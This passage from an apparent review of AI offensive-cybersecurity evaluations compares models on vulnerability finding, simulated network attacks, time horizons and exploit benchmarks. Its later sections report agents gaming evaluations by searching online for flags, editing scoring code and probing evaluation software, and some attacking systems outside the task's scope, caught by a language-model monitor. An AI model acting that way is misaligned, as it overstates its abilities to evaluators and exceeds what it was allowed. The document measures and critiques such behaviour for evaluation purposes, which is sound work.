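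His argument is compatible with all of this. He divides security work into stages, such as choosing where to look, spotting the flaw, checking it and repairing it, and argues that ordinary software can handle much of the choosing. Anthropic's scaffold also directs each run to one file. If a cheap model can recognise a flaw in the code it is shown, a defender can afford to run it on every file and may not need an expensive model to decide where to look.

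The more damaging objection is that a model which calls all code vulnerable would also have found the FreeBSD flaw. After a reader raised this point, Fort gave the models the repaired version of the function, and they correctly called it safe in only 6 of 19 runs. GPT-OSS-120b was right every time, but GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1 each reported a vulnerability in all three runs. Those three models' success on the original function is therefore no evidence that they could tell flawed code from sound code. The repaired function is a hard case because it still looks much like the flawed one, but even a far lower rate of false alarms would overwhelm a reviewer with thousands of functions to check.

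Fort then built a scanner, described in *System Over Model*, to test the argument on whole files. A cheap model writes a briefing on each file, looks for flaws, and reviews each finding several times using a text search over the project. Six models each made three runs on the 1,653-line file with the FreeBSD flaw. They detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and correctly did not report it in 17 of 18 runs on the repaired version. GPT-OSS-20b, which had raised a false alarm every time in the first test, raised none in this one, but it missed the real flaw once, which it had not done before. The extra review stages probably made much of the difference, although the prompts and the amount of code had also changed.

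Next, the scanner checked about 35,000 FreeBSD kernel files with one of OpenAI's smallest models. Nobody told the model where to look, which removes the main objection to the first test. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. Fort ranked them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. Several were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one and began to commit a fix.

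This is good evidence that a cheap model in a suitable scaffold can find new flaws in a large, well-maintained project, but it doesn't show that such a model equals Mythos Preview. Fort writes that the scanner would probably miss many of the flaws that AISLE's full system found in the encryption library OpenSSL. He doesn't say how many of the hundreds of findings were false. The total price of under $100 covers model calls but not the time people spent on review. His comparison with Anthropic's "tens of thousands of dollars" for the FreeBSD flaw is also loose, because the figure Carlini and colleagues give is for the thousand runs on OpenBSD.

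Anthropic's best evidence comes from tests that ran its own models on the same targets. In one test, each model made a single run from each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 mild crashes, in the two lowest of five grades, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took complete control of ten programs, which neither of the others did. On known flaws in Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Fort's tests don't contradict these results, because he asked the small models to discuss exploitation and never had them build and run an exploit. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that the ability to build complete attacks concerned Anthropic more than the ability to find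 flaws.

Independent assessments mostly agree that the evidence of an advance is stronger for building exploits than for finding flaws. Epoch AI combined the benchmark results, most of which measure exploit building, into an index and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was much less sure about finding flaws, because Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits to search their code, and greater spending would uncover more flaws with any capable model. In curl, a heavily checked software library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Anthropic's partners often praised the model's low rate of false alarms, which saves human effort even when an older model could have found the same flaw.

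Fort's emphasis on the scaffold also has some support. Aspen Digital, a policy programme, reports that the security researcher Niels Provos used Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a scaffold to reproduce the kind of findings reported for Mythos Preview. However, those models are far stronger than the ones in Fort's first test. An experiment could settle more of the dispute by running Mythos Preview and a cheap model in both scaffolds, on the same unseen projects and with the same amount of money, and counting false alarms as well as finds.

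Fort's appendix contains one small comparison of reasoning and chat models. He showed more than 25 models a short program that looks vulnerable but is safe because it discards the user's input. The reasoning model o3 got it right in all three trials, and DeepSeek-R1 in all four. The chat models GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 failed all three of their trials, and GPT-4.1 failed its only one. Written reasoning ought to help with this task, which requires following a value through several steps. However, the reasoning model o4-mini succeeded in only one of three trials, and GPT-OSS-120b, also a reasoning model, failed. Fort presents this as a case of small models beating large ones, but among OpenAI's models, the division between reasoning and chat models fits the results about as well. One program, which the models may have seen in training, is too little evidence to decide between the two explanations.

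### The same agents with and without source code

XBOW tested Mythos Preview and competing models in its own agents on the same targets, which avoids the biggest weakness of that dispute. The targets are open-source web applications, frozen at a version with a known vulnerability. The agent can take up to 80 actions, such as running a script, and succeeds only if it proves that the vulnerability can be exploited.

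Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models also had the source code. These are relative reductions, so the number of additional vulnerabilities Mythos Preview found depends on how many Opus 4.6 missed. For example, if Opus 4.6 missed 40 of 100 vulnerabilities without the code and 20 with it, Mythos Preview would miss about 23 and 9. Its relative advantage would be larger with the source code, but its lead would shrink from 17 vulnerabilities to 11. Whether the source code appears to widen or narrow the gap between two models can therefore depend on which measure a report gives.

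Ziegler also removed the live website and left the agent only the code. This hurt performance more than removing the code did, even though every flaw in the set was visible in the code. Mythos Preview's performance fell less than other models' did, which fits his view that reading code is its greatest strength. An evaluator who tested only on source code would therefore see a larger advantage for Mythos Preview than a customer who wants live websites tested. XBOW's business is testing live websites, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that losing the website hurts more, and outsiders can't check the result because the company's benchmark is private.

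The results also depended on the choice of measure. When compared by number of actions, Mythos Preview was well ahead of Opus 4.6 but only somewhat ahead of GPT-5.5. Its lead looked much clearer when Ziegler plotted the odds of success against output tokens. That chart changes both the measure of effort and the scale for success, and odds stretch differences near the top of the scale. A rise from 90% to 95% is 5 percentage points but more than doubles the odds, from 9 to 19. When he compared the models by estimated running cost, Mythos Preview was no longer the best choice. None of the models in these comparisons was a chat model.

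One of XBOW's smaller tests shows how optimising prompts for one model can affect a comparison. The models had to judge whether a script was safe to run against a customer's website. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, was right 90.1% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6 and 77.8% for Mythos Preview. XBOW had optimised the prompts for Haiku, so Ziegler treats Opus 4.6 as the fairer comparison for Mythos Preview. Many of Mythos Preview's errors came from applying the written rules literally, while the people who labelled the scripts had followed the intent behind them. Clearer rules might therefore have raised its score.

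## Tests on simulated networks and tasks measured in human time

A task doesn't distinguish two models if both solve it or both fail it. Such ties are common when an evaluator compares an old chat model with a current reasoning model, because one is so much stronger. Longer tests can place both models on one scale. Evaluators can give an agent credit for each part of an attack it completes, and they can measure difficulty in the hours a skilled person would need, a unit that doesn't change when new models come out. Running each model many times shows how reliably it reaches a given stage.

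### Steps completed on The Last Ones

AISI built its cyber ranges because capture-the-flag tasks test skills in isolation. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the project, adds that these tasks lack realism and poorly represent the monitoring on real networks.

The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four separate sections. The agent starts without login details, and the attack ends when it controls the whole network. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and the score was the average number of steps completed. A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

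AISI's charts also mark nine milestones in the attack, the last at step 32. McFadyen and colleagues instead call each of the 32 steps a milestone. An agent at milestone 9 has therefore finished the attack in AISI's charts, but has completed less than a third of it by McFadyen and colleagues' count.

| Model | Type | Full solves of The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Chat | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reasoning | None |
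| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | Reasoning | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Reasoning | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Reasoning | 3 of 10 |

Reports disagree about GPT-5.5's solve rate. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives 2 solves in 10 attempts, from AISI's initial test. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives 3 in 10. The May figure is the better one to quote because it is later and comes directly from the evaluator. AISI does not explain the change in that post. It may have tested a different version of the model, because The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes the chart with the new results as showing "GPT-5.5-Cyber". The difference matters little because, with ten attempts, the 95% confidence intervals for the true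 success rate overlap widely, at about 3% to 56% for two solves and 7% to 65% for three.

Neither GPT-4o nor Opus 4.6 achieved a full solve, but Opus 4.6 completed more steps. It got past step 11 on average and was the next best model after the first version of Mythos Preview, while GPT-4o's curve levels off early, according to The Decoder. This is one of the few published comparisons of a chat model with recent reasoning models on a long security task. The gap in capability is large, but reasoning is only one possible cause, since GPT-4o is about two years older than the others.

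The average can also obscure large differences between runs. The first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts. Its three full solves contributed 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven attempts averaged only about 18. A model that stopped at step 22 every time would have the same average but would never take over the network.

The newer version's six solves suggest an improvement, but a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time if both versions had the same true success rate. Results on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, make a real improvement more likely. The newer version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had solved it before, including the first version of Mythos Preview. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system and has only seven steps, so the number of steps in a range is a poor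 guide to its difficulty.

### What a stall can mean

Steps within one range also differ in difficulty, so progress often stops at a particular obstacle. GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, used slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model to reach step 7 of The Last Ones. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that one can't tell from such a curve whether a model lacked the security skill for the next step or lost the ability to keep planning and working over a long run.

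The distinction matters for comparing chat models with reasoning models because reasoning might help more with one problem than the other. To tell the two problems apart, an evaluator could restart the agent just past the obstacle. If it then completed many more steps, the obstacle was probably the main problem. If it soon stalled again, the evaluator could give it the later steps as separate short tasks to see whether it had the skills for them.

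Results on short tasks do not reliably predict how far a model gets on a range. On 70 of AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as Opus 4.5. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. Still, equal scores on short exercises would not show that a chat model and a reasoning model would do equally well in a long attack.

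### A hardened network with no planted route

The Last Ones contains weaknesses that its designers arranged into a route to the target. AISI did not build such a route into Zero Energy, a harder range whose results it published on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the NCSC's review found no complete path to the target. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range.

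The agent had to gain administrative control of the research section of the network, and received no guidance beyond that goal. Two OpenAI models managed it every time:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. That time is how long the model ran, while the 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate of how long a person would take, so the two are not comparable.

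Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence of reliability on this network. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 74% to 100%, but it applies only to this network.

Sol's failure is harder to interpret. Help Net Security and Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, report that it failed every attempt, but neither gives the number of attempts or the token budget. No successes in three attempts would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 71%, and no successes in ten with a rate as high as 31%. The budget also matters. A limit of 50 million tokens, for example, would have stopped more than half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs before they finished. The result is also reported only as pass or fail, so Sol could have failed at the start or just short of the goal.

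AISI ran the tests with OpenAI's safeguards switched off, so the results measure what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but neither people nor AI systems responded to signs of an attack. The results therefore don't show whether the models could evade an alert security team.

Some faults in the range made it easier than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines, although they still had no login details. AISI describes this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise". A Windows protection for stored credentials was off because it worked poorly inside the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users.

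These faults probably do not explain why the Astra models succeeded and Sol failed, if Sol started from the same position. But they make it uncertain how the models would compare on the network AISI meant to build. The missing outer layer might have stopped GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-6.2 Astra, or it might have stopped neither. AISI plans to test starting positions both outside and inside the network, which would help answer this. It also considers the results a minimum because a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them.

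### Scenarios, single skills and difficulty labels

Irregular tested Sol and GPT-6 Astra on three sets of tasks, which give a more detailed picture of the gap between them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
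| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Single skills: network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Single skills: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single skills: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

To build a scenario for CyScenarioBench, Irregular studies real incidents and turns the attackers' decisions into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes and what each one requires. It then creates a new environment to match, so that a model can't rely on remembered solutions. The benchmark design has three levels: single tasks, paths of several steps, and whole campaigns with more than one possible route. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten long scenarios at least once, but its average success rate was 59%.

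Irregular argues that a model may do well on separate tasks and still fail when it has to combine them. Sol's results fit this, since it scored 94% and 85% on two of the single-skill tests but only 27% on the scenarios. But errors add up over a long task even if the model has no weakness in planning. A model that succeeded at each step 94% of the time, for example, would complete a 21-step scenario about 27% of the time. To separate the two explanations, Irregular would need to test the steps of each scenario individually and compare the success rate those results predict with the actual one. It acknowledges that its tools for tracking how errors build up are still coarse.

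FrontierCyber uses current, real software and hardware. Each challenge has a goal that a program can check, such as running code on the target, but Irregular does not plant a flaw or provide a route to the goal. Success may require finding a previously unknown vulnerability or exploiting a known one in a realistic configuration. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34.

Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones. Irregular describes these labels as "predicted difficulty", so they don't measure how often models or people solved the challenges. A prediction could be wrong because the target had a shallow flaw, or because a task that takes people a long time happens to suit a model.

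Chance could account for the small rise from 14% to 17%. With 50 challenges under a label, for instance, a score of 15% would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Chance is less likely to have hidden a steep fall in scores from Easy to Hard, so the labels seem to have been of little use for ranking the challenges by their difficulty for Sol. The Easy challenges do appear to have been easier for GPT-6 Astra, but it too scored higher on Hard than on Medium. A statement that a model "solves 39% of hard hacking tasks" would therefore be less informative than it appears.

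The Elite result is also limited. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, the totals imply at most about 31 Elite challenges. Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to attacking fully hardened targets, yet the model got through AISI's hardened network in every completed run. "Hardened" is not a standard measure of difficulty, and the two results are compatible because Irregular's concerns individual products with strong protection, while AISI's concerns a whole network with many systems to try.

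### Human time as a unit of difficulty

A time horizon replaces such labels with the time a task takes a skilled person. AISI estimates time horizons from its collection of short, self-contained tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the times for the rest. It uses these times to estimate how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

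A common way to describe that fall is a curve of this form, where T is the human time and p(T) is the chance of success:

p(T) = 1 / (1 + (T / H)ᵏ)

H is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p(T) to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

H₈₀ = H × 0.25^(1/k)

If H is 60 minutes, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes when k is 1 and 30 minutes when k is 2. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore have different 80% horizons, because one fails more often on short tasks. The 80% horizon gives more weight to reliability, which matters when an attack depends on many successes in a row.

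AISI's main estimates use 80% reliability and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. On that basis, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model's own working time may differ, and the estimate applies to tasks like those in the collection, not to every security task of that length.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of leading models doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months for the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. The horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year at the earlier rate and about 5.9-fold at the revised one. The revised estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. A similar calculation with METR's software tasks gives 4.2 months.

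AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did far better than the trend predicted, but it couldn't tell whether they marked a new trend. AISI's longest task takes a person about 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the cap. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with the cap, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. When a model almost never fails on the longest tasks, the data can't show at what task length its success rate would fall to 80%, so its horizon could be somewhat longer than the longest task or many times longer.

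The trend also starts when reasoning models appeared, so it mainly tracks their progress rather than the gap between them and chat models. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* covers a longer period and reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019, falling to 5.7 months for models released since 2024. Reasoning training may have contributed to the faster growth, but so may other changes developers made over the same period.

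### How a token cap cuts off long tasks

A cap on tokens affects time horizons more than it affects an ordinary average, because longer tasks usually need more tokens. A power law is a simple way to describe the relationship:

N = a × Tᵇ

In the formula N = aT^b, N is the number of tokens a model needs for a successful attempt, T is the human time in hours, and a is the number of tokens needed for a one-hour task. Doubling the human time doubles the tokens needed if b is 1, and more than doubles them if b is greater than 1. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, the relationship is a straight line with slope b.

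With a cap of C tokens, the longest task that the model can finish is:

Tₘₐₓ = (C / a)^(1/b)

Suppose a model needs 100,000 tokens for a one-hour task, and the tokens it needs grow with task length to the power of 1.5. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, it could finish tasks of up to 25^(1/1.5), or about 8.5, hours. A 20-hour task would need about 9 million tokens, so the model would fail it on every attempt under the cap, even if it would always succeed with more tokens. Raising the cap to 50 million tokens would extend the limit to about 63 hours, so an evaluator would measure a horizon about seven times longer for the same model.

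Results under the cap also depend on both efficiency and skill. If a new version of this model needed half as many tokens for every task but could solve no additional tasks even without a cap, its limit under the 2.5-million-token cap would still rise from about 8.5 hours to 13.6. Whether a reasoning model could complete longer tasks than a chat model under the cap would likewise depend partly on whether its extra reasoning used fewer tokens than it saved by avoiding failed commands.

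Real tasks do not follow the line exactly. Two tasks that each take a person five hours can need very different numbers of tokens, so the cap usually reduces success gradually as tasks get longer. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when researchers repeated its failed tasks with 10 million tokens. Some of that rise may come from the repetition, because the model got another chance at the tasks it had failed while keeping credit for those it had solved.

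Human time also only partly predicts how many tokens a model needs. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five short-suite tasks that take humans more than eight hours, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. It failed most of its attempts at The Last Ones, which takes humans about 20 hours, with a limit of 100 million. A formula fitted to self-contained tasks would probably underestimate the tokens needed on a network, where the agent has to keep track of many machines and can spend a long time on the wrong one.

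Despite these problems, AISI needs its low cap because without it the latest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate their time horizons. Harder and longer tasks would remove that need.

### GPT-5 against human teams

Live hacking contests compare models with people directly, without estimates of how long a task should take. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered GPT-5, a reasoning model, in three of these contests for Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, and reported the results in *GPT-5 at CTFs*. GPT-5 came 25th of 368 active teams in the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, one of the year's hardest contests, finishing between teams ranked third and seventh in the world. It placed 49th of 474 in CorCTF and 43rd of 518 in snakeCTF. The organisers had written the challenges for these events, so the model couldn't have seen the solutions in training.

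GPT-5 competed with some human help. The researchers pasted challenges into ChatGPT or used Codex, and when ChatGPT gave an incorrect solution, they showed it the error message and it corrected the mistake. The contests tested GPT-5 on single challenges rather than a connected attack. It solved ten challenges across the three contests, which is a small sample of its abilities.

The percentile also depends on which teams the ranking includes. GPT-5 finished in the top 7% at ASIS CTF among teams that solved at least one challenge, and in the top 4% of all registered teams. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports that in an earlier contest with AI entrants, the best agent finished in the top 10% of all teams but only the top 21% of active ones. Many people who register for a contest never try seriously, so including them makes an AI entrant look better.

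Contest times are an even less reliable basis for a time horizon. GPT-5 Pro found the solution to one cryptography challenge in 35 minutes. The fastest human team took 25 minutes, and the median time among teams that solved it was 5 hours and 52 minutes. Reworr and colleagues measured the median from the challenge's publication, so it could include hours that teams spent asleep or on other challenges. The challenge could therefore count as a 25-minute task or a six-hour task, depending on which human time an evaluator used. *Cybench* uses the time of the first team to solve each task, which tends to give low figures.

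Rankings against people are also hard to compare across years because the opponents change. Reworr and colleagues observed that at least a quarter of participants at another hacking event used AI. As more participants use it, a model could fall in the rankings without getting worse. To compare a chat model with a reasoning model by ranking, researchers would need to enter both in the same contest with the same amount of human help. Palisade did not enter a chat model alongside GPT-5.

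### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

Some tasks are not useful for comparing the models, even if their human times are accurate. If a task is so hard that both models nearly always fail (a floor effect) or so easy that both nearly always succeed (a ceiling effect), their scores will be almost the same even if one model is more capable.

Suppose a reasoning model's odds of solving any task are ten times those of a chat model:

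| Task | Chat model | Reasoning model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 points |
| Moderate | 30% | 81% | 51 points |
| Very hard | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.9 points |

The advantage in odds is the same in every row, but an evaluator would see a large gap only on the moderate task. If each model attempted the very hard task ten times, there would be a 90% chance that neither would succeed even once. The evaluator might then conclude that reasoning makes no difference.

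AISI's short tasks have sometimes been too hard or too easy to show differences between models. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, so earlier chat and reasoning models all scored zero on them. Mythos Preview later solved them 73% of the time. Leading models have solved all of the basic tasks since at least February 2026, so those tasks can no longer distinguish between them. The basic tasks may still be useful for comparing two older chat models.

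High scores cause a similar problem in Irregular's single-skill tests. GPT-6 Astra led Sol by 32 points on CyScenarioBench but by only 6 on network attacks, where Sol's score of 94% left no room for a larger lead. The smaller gap therefore does not mean that the models were closer in skill at attacking networks. The evasion test is better evidence of similarity because both models scored just over 50% and had room to do better or worse.

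Other measurements can distinguish two models when both succeed every time or neither finishes. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third as long as the other and cost about 40% as much. Counting completed steps can distinguish models that never finish, but only if the weaker model completes some of them. If a chat model can't get past the start of a range, it scores zero however close it came to completing the first step, and the comparison then measures only the other model's progress.

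To measure the gap between a chat model and a reasoning model, an evaluator should therefore start with tasks the chat model sometimes solves and add longer ones until the reasoning model sometimes fails. AISI's set of 70 short tasks has a suitable spread, with 18 for technical people with little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. A range could progress similarly, from early steps that an older chat model can complete to later ones that challenge the strongest reasoning models. Zero Energy's reported scores currently show no such progression, so running GPT-4o on it would almost certainly add another zero without showing how far the model trails Sol.

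## What run records show behind the scores

An agent may score zero on a task because it lacked the skill, refused to try or lost its connection to the practice server, and it may succeed by taking a shortcut. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to read the record of the run (the log or transcript), which contains the prompt, the model's messages, its commands and their results.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, reviewed hundreds of agent logs and found that some scores were too high and others too low. Some agents had looked up flags in online blogs or edited the code that scored them. Others scored too low because of missing tools or faulty graders. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of tasks from METR, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

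### Errors in single answers and in long runs

When a chat model answers a quiz question without tools, the whole record is one prompt and one response, and not much can go wrong outside the model. The model may have memorized or guessed the answer, the answer key may be wrong, or the grader may misread the reply.

An agent built on either a chat model or a reasoning model can run into all of these problems and many more, because it can also search for the solution, tamper with the grader or encounter a crashed server. A chat model's quiz score and a reasoning model's score as an agent are therefore likely to contain different errors.

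Some of these errors have little to do with security. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at 71 capture-the-flag tasks by agents based on nine models. Every agent had instructions from the scaffold to call a tool on each turn, but two of them did so less than half the time.

Information can also leak from the test itself. *TAU-bench*, a benchmark outside security, came with an official agent whose prompt included worked examples. After testing that agent, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found from its logs that some of the examples were actual benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a subtler leak in a biology test. Models had to identify which of five candidate proteins worked, without being told that exactly one did. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred this from the name of a setting in the test environment.

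### How often agents tried to cheat

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, measures cheating on AISI's own capture-the-flag tasks. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is a shortcut to the goal that falls outside the task's scope or breaks its rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target and probing the evaluation software. The models were not prompted to do any of this.

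A language model acted as a monitor and reviewed the reasoning and actions in each run. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on cases that people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
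| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs. If the other models had about as many runs, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks the details of a model's training matter more. It tested no chat model, so the study doesn't show whether reasoning affects how often models cheat.

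AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases, but this is right only if false alarms are rare. Suppose 50 of 500 runs involve cheating, and a monitor catches 40 of them but also flags 18 honest runs. The measured rate would be 11.6%, higher than the true rate of 10%. Sometimes all the flags can be false alarms. Compagna (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* that a test of secure programming flagged 16 instances of possible cheating by GPT-6 Astra, and that a review cleared all 16.

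The rate also depends on the tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test with very hard or impossible exploit tasks, in which the agent could attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published two days later, reports 48% for the same model. Both rates are far above the 12.6% that AISI measured, perhaps because an agent has more reason to look for a workaround when it can't solve the task. The GPT-6 Astra model made no such attempt in this test.

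### Attempts, successes and rankings

Subtracting 14.1 points from GPT-5.4's score would be a mistake, because an attempt to cheat may fail and the agent may then solve the task properly. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them.

Evaluators still have to decide how to score runs in which they catch a model cheating. As a hypothetical example, two models each complete 100 runs and try to cheat about as often as the models with the highest and lowest rates in AISI's study. Model A tries to cheat in 14 runs and gets the flag by cheating in 10 of them. It solves 42 of the other 86 honestly. Model B tries to cheat in 8 runs, gets the flag by cheating in one, and solves 44 of the other 92 honestly.

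| Treatment of cheating runs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Count every flag | 52.0% | 45.0% |
| Score them as failures | 42.0% | 44.0% |
| Discard them | 48.8% | 47.8% |

Model A leads under two of the three rules, and Model B leads under the third. Discarding runs raises Model A's average if it tends to cheat when stuck, because its hardest runs are then excluded. Scoring them as failures may be too harsh, since Model A might have solved some of those tasks if there had been no shortcut. The best remedy is to close the shortcut and rerun the affected tasks with both models. If that costs too much, the evaluator can report the result under all three rules.

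### Memorised answers and the two versions of ExploitBench

A model that remembers a solution from its training breaks no rule, but its score overstates how well it would do on a new problem. Lee and Brumley (2026) tried to guard against this in *ExploitBench*. The benchmark has 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the agent receives a description and the code that repaired it, and has 300 turns to build an exploit. A grader with fixed rules checks for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice.

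The grader tests each submission in three rounds and changes the memory layout and secret values between them, so an exploit with an address copied from an old write-up should fail. Lee and Brumley checked 615 run records and found 429 submissions with fixed addresses, none of which earned credit. Nine models with three attempts at each flaw would make 1,107 runs, so the check seems to have covered only part of the main experiment. Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled out memorisation, and they saw agents reuse general techniques, much as a human expert would.

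In the main test, Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws, while the eight publicly available models did so on none. Four months later, OpenAI reported scores of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI suspects that memorisation inflated these scores. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different, publicly known flaw and used it to run its own code. Changing the memory layout between rounds can't prevent this, because the exploit worked.

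OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. On this version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%.

OpenAI scored the two versions differently, so the fall from 100% to 39.0% doesn't measure memorisation. The 100% combines the best results from five attempts at each flaw and allows partial credit, while the 39.0% is a rate of full code execution. A perfect score leaves no room for partial credit, so Astra must have achieved full code execution on each of the 41 flaws at least once. But taking the best of five attempts could raise the score considerably. The 39.0% is presumably an average over repeated attempts, since 39.0% of 20 flaws would be 7.8.

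Astra had five attempts at each new flaw. The share it exploited at least once could be as low as 39%, if it always succeeded on the same flaws, or as high as about 92% (1 − 0.61⁵), if it had a 39% chance on every flaw in each attempt.

The new version may also be harder. It includes attacks on official Chrome releases, and OpenAI warns that some of the vulnerabilities in it may not allow code execution. The 300-turn limit also lowered Sol's score. OpenAI calls the 5.5% result an artifact of that limit and reports 11.5% for a run that hit fewer limits.

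An evaluator could separate difficulty from memory by running both versions on a model trained before any of the flaws became public. If that model also did much worse on the new version, difficulty would explain at least part of the drop. But the flaws Lee and Brumley used date from 2024 onwards, and a model trained before then would probably fail nearly every task in both versions. Timing human experts on the two sets might work better.

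Memory can't explain all of Astra's lead over Sol. While working on the new version, Astra found and used two previously unreported vulnerabilities. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out the logic of compiled programs that the benchmark's makers wrote privately. Astra fully solved 88.0% of those tasks in a single attempt, compared with 55.9% for Sol. Irregular's tests on real products, without planted flaws, also support this conclusion.

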